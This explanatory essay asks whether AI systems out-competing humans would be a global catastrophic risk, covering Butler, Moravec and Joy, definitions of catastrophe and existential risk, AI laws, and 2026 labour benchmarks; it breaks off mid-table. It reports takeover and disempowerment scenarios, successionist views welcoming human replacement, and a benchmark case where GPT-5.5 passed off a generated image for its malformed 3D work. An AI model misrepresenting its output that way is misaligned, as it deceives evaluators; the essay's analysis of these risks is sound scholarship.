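# Whether AI systems that out-compete humans would be a global catastrophic risk

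## The argument and where it came from

People get their income, property and say in public affairs largely by being useful or dangerous to one another. They work, plan, bargain and sometimes fight, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to do most of this better or more cheaply. Out-competition here means that AI systems win, across most economic and strategic domains, the contests that give people income, resources and influence. The question is whether this would be a global catastrophic risk, defined roughly for now as a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. Some writers think it obviously would be. Others expect a transformation like earlier ones, and a few would welcome it even if humans disappeared, arguing that nothing shows humans are the best thing intelligence can produce.

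An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, such as running software, sending messages or spending money, whereas a plain chatbot only answers what someone types. A superintelligence is a system far better than the ablest people at nearly every mental task. The argument below does not strictly require one, since systems slightly better than people and much cheaper would already out-compete them in many areas. An aligned AI is a system that serves the people it is meant to serve. Those people may be all of humanity or the shareholders of one firm, so a perfectly aligned system can still be bad for everyone else.

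### Butler, Moravec and Joy

The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, set it out in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press of Christchurch in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". Butler argues that people are building their own successor as ruler of the earth. People copy and improve the machines they find useful, so machines evolve much as animals do through natural selection. Each improvement makes machines better able to regulate themselves. Butler predicts that this power will one day be to them what intellect is to humans, and that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

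Butler predicts that people's servitude to machines will be fairly comfortable. Man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably live better tame than he did wild. People feed machines, repair them and above all breed them, so losing humanity would hurt the machines at least as badly as losing every farm animal would hurt Britain. But this dependence lasts only until machines have reproductive organs of their own, which people have every motive to supply. Butler then calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find such a war impossible, their servitude has already begun. The letter is at least half a joke (it imagines the "fertile union" of two steam engines), but it makes a serious point that people are safe only as long as machines depend on them.

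In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would reach human equivalence within forty years, which means by 2028. Readers still argue over whether he meant minds or only a personal computer with enough computing power for one. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* Mind Children, he argues that human culture, the knowledge and technique people hand down outside their genes, has so far needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass culture on without human help. He writes that human DNA is then "out of a job", and the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny."

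*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) estimated when computers would match the human brain. Moravec compared the circuitry that detects edges and motion in the human retina with computer vision programs, and estimated that matching a retina takes a billion computations a second, about what a supercomputer of the day could manage. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave ten trillion computations a second, or ten thousand supercomputers. Computing had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, and at that pace a single supercomputer would match the brain in about 27 years, with cheaper machines following later. His timetable ran from robots with the brainpower of reptiles in 2000–2010, through mammals and primates, to "human-class" robots in 2030–2040. The estimate is shaky because it treats the rest of the brain as if it were more retina, and Moravec acknowledged that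 fast hardware would not by itself provide the software.

Unlike most people who quote him, Moravec did not mind the prospect of robots out-competing humans. In the 1993 essay, the robots are either "a worthy successor" or humanity itself in a new form, depending on one's point of view. A 1999 review of his later book *Robot* in The Futurist quotes him calling such machines children of our minds, which will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". Moravec assumes they will share our values, which matters because heirs that did not would be a different prospect.

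Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by much the same future. He published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Dixon (2000), writing in *Manifest Technology* that autumn, reported Joy's warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and his challenge to technologists to consider the moral side of their work. Joy also repeated a point of Moravec's from biology, that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. The competitor doesn't have to be hostile; it only has to put the same land and energy to better use. Applied to AI, this is only an analogy, because humans, unlike wild species, own property, pass laws and would be designing their own rivals. Much of the current dispute is about whether those differences are enough to save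 humans.

### The dispute since 2025

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, a billionaire technology investor, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and then said yes. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with this exchange and treats it as a glimpse of an antihuman ideology in the AI industry. The pause is thin evidence for an ideology, but Thiel then expressed a position when he talked about people changing their hearts, minds and whole bodies until they become immortal and quite unlike present humans.

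More such remarks surfaced in 2026. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) begins with a guest's paraphrase of a speech at a Silicon Valley dinner party. In the guest's account, the host congratulated his guests, all of whom worked in AI, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically. On 5 October, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, shows the post with more than five million views and notes that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, read it that way and called it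 terrifying. Musk's sentence could also mean that humans create superintelligence and go on living.

### The argument in five premises

Behind the headlines there is an argument that one can write down. The case for calling out-competition a catastrophe runs as follows.

1. AI systems will out-compete people in most economic and strategic tasks.
2. People will then lose resources and influence.
3. That loss would gravely harm people worldwide and be hard to reverse.
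4. Nothing about what replaces them makes up for it.
5. Harm of that kind is what "global catastrophic risk" means.

The conclusion concerns a risk, so nobody has to be certain of the premises. Suppose someone gives each of the first four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each it is still about 6 per cent, which is a lot for a harm of this size. So a critic who merely doubts the premises has not disposed of the risk; for that, one has to be confident that at least one of them is false. The same arithmetic should embarrass anyone who announces the catastrophe as a near certainty, because four separate claims would all have to be close to certain. (The fourth is partly a moral claim, but people can be unsure about those too.)

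Sceptics about AI progress reject the first step of the argument. They think that present methods will not produce systems able to win most of these contests, or not for a very long time. They can still agree that it would be dreadful if such systems were built.

Economists who expect gains from trade accept that AI systems might become better than people at everything, but deny that people must therefore lose their livelihoods. They appeal to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if someone else is better at making everything. On this view, AI systems would do best to concentrate on the work they are most needed for and buy the rest from people, who would still earn a living.

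Defenders of handover reject the third premise, that losing influence would gravely harm people. Handover means people deliberately giving aligned AI systems control of government or of the future, for people's own benefit. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that many people she met when she moved to San Francisco see this as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence exists, and that it was still much better than everyone dying. His view is compatible with the third premise, because a person can think disempowerment (people's loss of effective influence over the economy, the state and their own future) is better than extinction and still consider it a catastrophe.

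Successionists think it would be good or acceptable for artificial systems to take humanity's place, so they reject the claim that nothing makes up for the loss. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes *Vox*'s definition, which says that successionists regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) argues against a similar view he once held. He finds the idea in *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, which compares simple organisms, whose genes dictate nearly everything about them, with humans, who can also learn, and machines that can redesign themselves at every level, including their hardware. Shapiro's other example is Dan Faggella, who argues that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

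Torres dislikes the word "successionism" because it leaves out many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over. Torres argues that many of them want to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or being uploaded to computers, and that some of them reject successionism outright. This matters for the fourth premise because people who expect to be among the posthumans need to show only that they will still be there to enjoy the flourishing, not that somebody else's flourishing compensates for the loss of humanity.

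Finally, some people could accept the argument so far but object to calling the outcome a "catastrophe". They reserve that word for sudden events, and a decline over three centuries doesn't happen on a particular date.

### How often people make the argument

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a rough count based on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many scientists and technologists. Two language models broke each speaker's opinions about AI into premises and conclusions, and a third model reconciled the two versions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from its September 2026 revision.

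The corpus contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The argument that AI makes humans obsolete and becomes a "successor species" appeared in 7 chains from 6 speakers. It was a minority argument, but only four of the 32 pessimistic lines of reasoning appeared more often. The most common, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, was the more familiar fear of a superintelligence whose goals leave no room for people.

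As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, the successor argument has four steps: AI reaches or passes human ability across broad domains; humans no longer have any necessary role; AI can copy itself and run independently, or is simply the next stage of development; and AI therefore takes the dominant position, leaving humans marginal or obsolete. These steps cover only the first two of the five premises. Listeners have to conclude for themselves that the outcome would be bad, and not all of them would. One guest on the podcast held that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the AI would at least carry on doing something interesting.

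Across the whole existential-risk debate, 40 per cent of the disagreements between optimists and pessimists were about causes, 26 per cent were about forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about values. This suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about whether and how people would lose out. However, the recordings cover only one host's guests, and the debate is mostly about disasters that both sides would hate. Agreement on values is most likely to break down over succession, which takes up a small part of the recordings.

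### Five test cases

Five imagined futures help to keep the premises apart. In all of them AI systems have already won.

1. *Violent displacement.* AI systems kill most people while taking land, energy and materials for their own purposes. The few survivors are in no position to resist.
2. *Pricing out.* No one attacks people or seizes what they own. They simply can no longer afford land, energy and food, because AI systems can always pay more.
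3. *Comfortable dependence.* People live long, healthy and pleasant lives on what AI systems provide. They have no say in how those systems run the world, and never will again.
4. *Peaceful succession.* Humans choose to have fewer children and dwindle over centuries, with no one forcing or deceiving them. Artificial minds with rich lives of their own remain.
5. *Empty succession.* Outwardly everything happens just as in peaceful succession. The artificial systems that remain experience nothing at all.

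The older writers' predictions fit these cases. Butler's well-fed, domesticated humans live in comfortable dependence. Joy's point about superior competitors applies equally to humans being priced out and to humans being massacred. Moravec hoped for something like peaceful succession, which differs from empty succession in that the machines are conscious. He thought he saw the beginnings of awareness in the machines of his own day and believed it would grow into consciousness comparable with that of humans. If he was wrong about that but right about the rest, the future he looked forward to is the fifth case, empty succession.

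## What counts as a global catastrophic risk

The last of the five premises concerns the meaning of "global catastrophic risk". Someone could agree that AI systems will out-compete humans, that people will lose resources and influence, and that the loss will be grave and hard to reverse, but still deny that this is a global catastrophic risk. Philosophers and legislators define catastrophe in different ways, and their definitions classify the five test cases differently. Under one American statute, for instance, peaceful succession is an existential outcome, while a massacre that leaves a few thousand people alive is not.

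### Damage to human well-being

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers from asteroids to AI, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) admit that the term "global catastrophic risk" "lacks a sharp definition". They use it loosely for a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Their candidates include volcanic eruptions, pandemics, economic collapse and "worldwide tyrannies".

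They also give a rough sense of scale. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some region of the world escapes it, but one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion does not. They deliberately leave the threshold between those figures vague. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, used the upper figures as the definition, which is more precise than what the editors wrote.

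A worldwide collapse in wages would pass the threshold of ten trillion dollars within a year, since that is only $1,250 for each of eight billion people. But the size of the loss depends on whose losses are counted. A pandemic makes the whole economy smaller, so the editors had no need to distinguish a loss to the economy from a loss to people. If AI systems priced humans out, total output could rise sharply while most people lost everything. The world as a whole would then show no economic loss, and the case would have to qualify as a global catastrophic risk through deaths or damage to human well-being.

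Bostrom and Cirkovic grade the severity of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability, as Bostrom did in *Existential Risks* in 2002. Scope ranges from one person to a locality, a large part of humanity ("global" scope) and all the generations that could ever exist. Intensity ranges from "imperceptible" to "endurable" (significant harm that does not completely destroy quality of life) and "terminal" (death, or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life). A global catastrophic risk has at least global scope and at least endurable intensity.

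Comfortable dependence doesn't fit this scheme well. It has the widest possible scope, since no later generation will have a say either, but life is pleasant. It qualifies only if having no say makes even a pleasant life significantly worse. The "worldwide tyrannies" on the editors' list don't settle whether it does, because real tyrannies have usually made people miserable as well as powerless.

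A global catastrophe can happen slowly. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the famines in British India, Stalinist totalitarianism, and the deaths of native Americans from smallpox and other diseases after European colonisers arrived. Some of these lasted for generations. Bostrom and Cirkovic also treat climate change as a danger whose worst effects might take decades or centuries. So anyone who reserves the word "catastrophe" for sudden events is using it more narrowly than the book that defined the term.

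### The American statute

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of "events or incidents consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

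This wording differs from the 2008 definition in two ways. It concerns harm to human civilisation instead of human well-being, and it mentions events or incidents. That phrase most naturally means things that happen on a particular date, although the statute has no time limit and a lawyer could argue that a century of market transactions is a long series of events. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who wrote the first assessment under the Act, shorten the phrase to "incidents" when they introduce the subject, a word that suits an earthquake much better than a falling birth rate. A third definition in the Act, which Pielke sets beside the other two in *Global Existential Risks*, covers "global catastrophic and existential threats". It depends only on how severe a threat's consequences may be, so it includes slow processes more easily.

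### Existential risk

Existential risks are the worst of the global catastrophic risks. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) quotes the best-known definition, from Bostrom's 2002 paper, of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012; published in *Global Policy* in 2013) changes the wording a little, to "premature" extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential".

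Bostrom's wording does not mention human beings. Ord's does, but he includes in "humanity" any new moral agents that people give rise to. Artificial minds could qualify under either definition, so the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is not automatically an existential catastrophe for either author. (What "humanity" should consist of is a question about value, and the case for counting successors comes later.)

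Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a philosopher might want such a broad definition. She first considers the obvious candidate, human extinction, and finds two problems with it. Humans will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. And if another kind of being replaced humans, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new beings had the properties that made humans matter so much, which for Greaves are intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel). Her revised definition therefore refers to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom's definition does not include the word "sentient", and machines that experience nothing could meet its requirement of intelligence.

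Even the repaired version leaves out futures that seem about as bad as extinction. Greaves mentions a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence, a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the world, and a climate so damaged that the Earth can support far fewer people. She proposes using premature extinction as a benchmark and calling any event existential if it is nearly as bad or worse. As she acknowledges, this works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad. Others would need a different benchmark.

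### What happens and what was to be expected

Greaves then asks how to measure an event's badness. One can judge it by the value actually lost because of the event (ex post) or by the loss one should have expected beforehand (ex ante).

Judged by results, helping a stranger across the road would be an existential catastrophe if a long chain of accidents led from it to a permanent dictatorship a century later, because the act would have brought about the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves thinks one could live with this implication, though it is a little strange. Judging by results also means that people living under a new world dictatorship can't be certain whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because they can't be certain that the dictatorship is permanent. The same is true of people in comfortable dependence, because the case stipulates that they will never regain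 a say, which no one inside it could check.

Most authors judge catastrophes by lost potential. The simplest reading of "potential" is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves rejects this reading with the example of a world dictatorship that has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future remains possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen, yet the definition was surely meant to cover such a takeover. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible does not help either, since permanent dictatorships are frightening largely because humanity would not be acting wisely.

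She therefore prefers expected value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each of them is. On her definition an existential catastrophe brings about "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Write V for the value of the future, C for the event in question, and X for everyone dying at once and painlessly. Leaving permanence aside for a moment, C is an existential catastrophe if

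E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where E stands for expected value and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests that 90 per cent would do for α, and so would 50 per cent.

As an illustration, suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 if everyone dies. A dictatorship is worth 5 if it lasts and 100 if people overthrow it, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening. Its expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or just under 6, so the takeover destroys about 94 per cent of the future's expected value. That makes it an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is 50 or 90 per cent, even though people might escape it. If comfortable dependence is worth 30, it destroys 70 per cent and is an existential catastrophe only on the 50 per cent threshold. If it is worth 60, it destroys 40 per cent and meets neither threshold. How pleasant the dependence is matters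 less than how much better the alternatives would probably have been, so people who expected free humans to manage the future badly will judge it more leniently.

Greaves interprets "if C" in terms of what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal, an approach called counterfactual imaging. This distinction matters for slow losses. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship uses advanced AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. If other people later learned the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, so a definition that simply updated on the news would count the discovery as the catastrophe. Greaves's definition counts the takeover instead, because learning the truth causes no loss of control. By the same reasoning, people could lose control of their future to AI systems years before anyone finds out.

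The requirement of permanence also excludes temporary catastrophes. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but it stops. Similarly, if AI systems priced billions of people out of food and the survivors then regained control and rebuilt, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

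### Slow routes to a permanent loss

These definitions concern outcomes, and a bad outcome can arrive quickly or slowly. In a paper on two types of existential risk from AI, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive risk involves an abrupt and overwhelming event, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that worsen one another, such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the decay of trust. A society may survive each one, but together they weaken its ability to recover until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

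The accumulative route still ends in a collapse, but several of the test cases don't. Comfortable dependence has no final shock, and neither does peaceful succession, unless one counts the death of the last human. Kasirzadeh's distinction therefore shows that an existential catastrophe need not start suddenly, but the claim that it need not involve a disaster needs a further argument.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take that step. In this October 2026 paper they treat existential catastrophe as a family of three endpoints, which can overlap:

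- *Human extinction*, when no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
- *Irreversible civilisational collapse*, when people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep up or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- *Permanent disempowerment*, when people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

The third can happen while people remain numerous and prosperous, and the described route to it involves no acute disaster. People and institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems that seem abler or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could object or change course. Delegation alone is not enough, since people can delegate a great deal and keep the power to take it back. Decades without a recovery would not prove that the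 loss was permanent without an explanation of why recovery was no longer possible.

This proposal helps sort claims, but it is conceptual analysis and offers no evidence that any of the three will happen. It also contains a value judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that calling disempowerment existential means deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. They add that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* is existential only on the assumption that it also ends humanity's prospects, so anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to revise the list.

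### Catastrophic risk in AI law

Recent AI laws define catastrophic risk in order to put duties on companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

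California's threshold is far below the scale of a global catastrophe. An incident with 51 deaths meets it, while Bostrom and Cirkovic regard 10,000 deaths as too few. But because the rule applies to single incidents, 200,000 separate incidents with 50 deaths each would kill ten million people without any of them qualifying. Pricing people out wouldn't qualify either, because an AI system that outbids a family for land has not stolen anything, and no particular purchase kills more than 50 people. The rule makes sense for a legislature that wants to hold a developer responsible, since it needs something it can trace to that developer's model, but it is no guide to whether a slow loss would be a catastrophe.

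The EU's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or require the harm to come from a single incident. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies may follow to show that they comply. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

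A gradual loss of influence could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe. It is less clear whether a company would have to do anything about it, since its duties concern its own model. Millions of purchases by AI systems from dozens of firms might price people out, even if each system is under control and doing what its owner wants.

### The five cases against the definitions

| Definition | Violent displacement | Pricing out | Comfortable dependence | Peaceful succession | Empty succession |
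|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, 2008 book | Yes | Yes | Only if powerlessness is itself a serious harm | Probably not | Only if missing future lives count |
| US Act, global catastrophic risk | Yes | Harm yes, "event" doubtful | Doubtful | Harm arguable, "event" doubtful | Harm yes, "event" doubtful |
| US Act, existential risk | Not while anyone survives | Only if everyone dies | No | Yes | Yes |
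| Loss of potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Yes, unless the AI systems' own future is good | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if much better futures are closed off | No, if the successors' future is good enough | Yes, if a future without experience is worthless |
| Loss of expected value (Greaves) | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if permanent | Depends on the threshold | No, and possibly the reverse | Yes, unless the machines create minds that fare well |
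| Family of three endpoints | Yes | Yes, if permanent | Yes | Yes, unless successors count | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| EU, systemic risk | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The definitions differ most on peaceful succession. Under the American statute it is an existential outcome because no humans are left, however content the last of them were. Under Bostrom's definition it may not be a catastrophe, because intelligent life that began on Earth continues and develops in a desirable way. The same is true under Ord's definition, provided the artificial minds are moral agents and their future is as good as what humans could have had. Greaves's approach even allows it to be the opposite of a catastrophe, which she, following Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls an existential "eucatastrophe". This is an event that raises the expected value of the future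 by about as much as that future was already worth, or more. Someone who thinks that trillions of flourishing artificial minds would be far better than anything humans could manage ought to put peaceful succession in that category.

Comfortable dependence can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because people lose everything they might have done with their future. On most of these definitions, though, the loss must be permanent, so it would not count as existential if people could take back control whenever they chose, even after 500 years.

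Violent displacement is the most uncomfortable case. If AI systems killed most of humanity, the catastrophe might not count as existential under Bostrom's definition, because the AI systems are also intelligent and originated on Earth. If they went on to build a wonderful civilisation of their own, its value could in principle make up for the lives they took. Many readers will see this as a flaw in the definition, or at least in adding up value that way. The killings would still be a global catastrophe under the 2008 definition, which is about human well-being and does not take into account what the AI systems do afterwards.

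Empty succession leaves nobody for the future to be good for, but it may still fall outside Bostrom's definition. It does not meet his first clause if the machines count as intelligent life, and it meets his second only if a future without experience is not "desirable". Greaves also notes that machines that feel nothing might go on to create large numbers of beings that do feel and that live well. Even the extinction of humanity by unfeeling AI would then not have to be an existential catastrophe. The fifth test case excludes this possibility by assuming that only the artificial systems remain, but nobody observing the start of such a process could know that this would be the outcome.

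### When a catastrophe is also a risk

Calling an outcome a catastrophic risk means that it would be very bad and that it might happen. Extraterrestrials enslaving humanity next week would be a catastrophe, but hardly anyone thinks it is likely enough that governments should prepare for it.

In the literature, a threat can count as a risk even if it is very unlikely. Baum describes global catastrophic risks as those of the greatest magnitude, whatever their probability. The US Act, according to the text on govinfo, requires a list of threats that includes "even those that may have very low likelihood". Bostrom and Cirkovic also count subjective risks, which come from ignorance. For example, an empty cave is unsafe for someone who doesn't know whether it contains a lion, and that person can reasonably stay out. They apply the same reasoning to physics experiments that almost certainly cannot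 harm anyone.

The conclusion that out-competition is a global catastrophic risk is interesting only if the probability is high enough to affect what people should do. If any probability above zero were enough, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. There are no statistics for most dangers of this kind, and Bostrom and Cirkovic accept that estimates will rest largely on plausibility arguments, analogies and judgement. The probability of a loss of power is best discussed alongside the ways it could happen.

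The definition also affects which probabilities count towards the total. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total chance of an existential outcome into the chance of one with a civilisation-scale disaster and the chance of one without. If the first were 2 per cent and the second 5 per cent, the total would be 7 per cent, but an analyst who counted only disasters would report 2 per cent.

### Four choices that decide the verdict

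Whether premise 5 holds depends mainly on four choices, and a person can make each of them separately.

Under the 2008 book's standard of serious damage to well-being, AI systems pricing people out would clearly be a global catastrophe, even if the harm weren't permanent. Definitions of existential risk require much more. A critic who shows that people would probably recover from losing to AI systems has therefore rebutted the claim of existential risk, but not the broader claim of global catastrophic risk, and this form of the argument depends only on the broader claim.

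Whether peaceful succession is a catastrophe depends on whose loss counts. It harms hardly anyone if only living people count, since those who die lived as they wished and had as many children as they wanted, but the loss is immense if future humans who never come to exist also count. The word "human" in the American statute excludes artificial minds, while the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could include them.

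Whether gains to others offset the loss is a separate question, because one can agree that artificial minds matter and still deny that their happiness makes up for what happened to people. People generally consider a massacre a catastrophe even if the invaders' grandchildren are happy. Definitions based on the total value of the future allow such offsetting, but the 2008 definition, which is based on damage to human well-being, does not. Premise 4 is that nothing makes up for the loss. Under a definition that doesn't allow offsetting, the conclusion follows without that premise.

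*Whether a slow process can qualify.* California's law excludes slow processes, the American statute is unclear, and the other definitions include them. Greaves notes that people usually mean something fairly definite by an "event". Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not. Similarly, people never regaining control is not an event, but the step that makes it very unlikely they ever will is one, even if it looks at the time like a routine change to a procurement contract.

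## What happens to work and income when AI does everything better

"Out-competed by AI" can mean that a person is worse than an AI system at some task, loses paid work to it, or loses housing, fuel or food because AI systems or their owners can pay more. Any one of these can happen without the others. Chess programs have outplayed every human for about two decades, yet grandmasters still make a living. A retired landlord has no job to lose, while someone on steady pay can lose a flat because a data centre has pushed up the price of land and electricity. Premise 1 of the argument is about AI doing tasks better than people, and premise 2 is about people losing resources. Paid work connects the two premises for people who own little.

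### Where AI stands against people in 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which in total took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

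When the test was released in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking on 10 November 2026 with 41.3 per cent, or about 99 of the 240 projects. The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored only about 21 per cent, so much of the latest increase comes from a single model.

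The AI is often cheaper as well. In the July round the testers let most models spend up to $50 per project and Fable 5 up to $150, while the average project had cost its client about $580 and the median $200. Some of the improvement that month came from better supporting software, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result. An employer could use the same software, so the gain is real, but the scores don't measure the models alone.

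Human judges matter a great deal. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, tuned on older models, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent where human evaluators gave 6.25. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch the substitution.

Another popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. It is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This assumption fails on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the human working time increases. Models still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which takes a professional little time, but they finish some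 coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A long time horizon in programming is therefore a poor guide to how much other work AI can do.

There is also good evidence on the other side. The Remote Labor Index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and projects that run for months. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review the index alongside two similar tests, APEX-Agents and OpenAI's GDPval, and expect scores on all three to track real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI can do a whole profession.

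Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran a harder test using its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. Someone else may still have to redo work that meets two-thirds of the criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, but the result is consistent with the 41 per cent.

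Labour market data show less about AI's effects than either side might expect. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that US companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. This is well under a tenth of one per cent of American workers. The count may be too low, since many firms give no reason for cuts, or too high, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to overhiring. In the Netherlands, Welingelichte Kringen reports, the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations fell from 13,000 to 11,000, but the national statistics office doesn't say whether AI contributed. Among freelancers on the platform Upwork, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* finds demand shifting between kinds of work, with larger budgets and more hours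 for projects that involve AI. OpenAI and Upwork did that research themselves, and both have an interest in the result.

So AI does not yet out-compete people across most of the economy, and these tests barely cover the strategic tasks in premise 1, such as bargaining or command. But the premise is a forecast, and the trend favours it. Within thirteen months, the 2.5 per cent figure was no longer a good reason for scepticism.

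### Comparative advantage, with numbers

If AI systems become better than people at everything, including physical work, economists who appeal to comparative advantage would still expect people to have jobs, since even the worst producer has a comparative advantage in something. An example shows how much this guarantees.

| | Units of A in an hour | Units of B in an hour | What one B costs in A |
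|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

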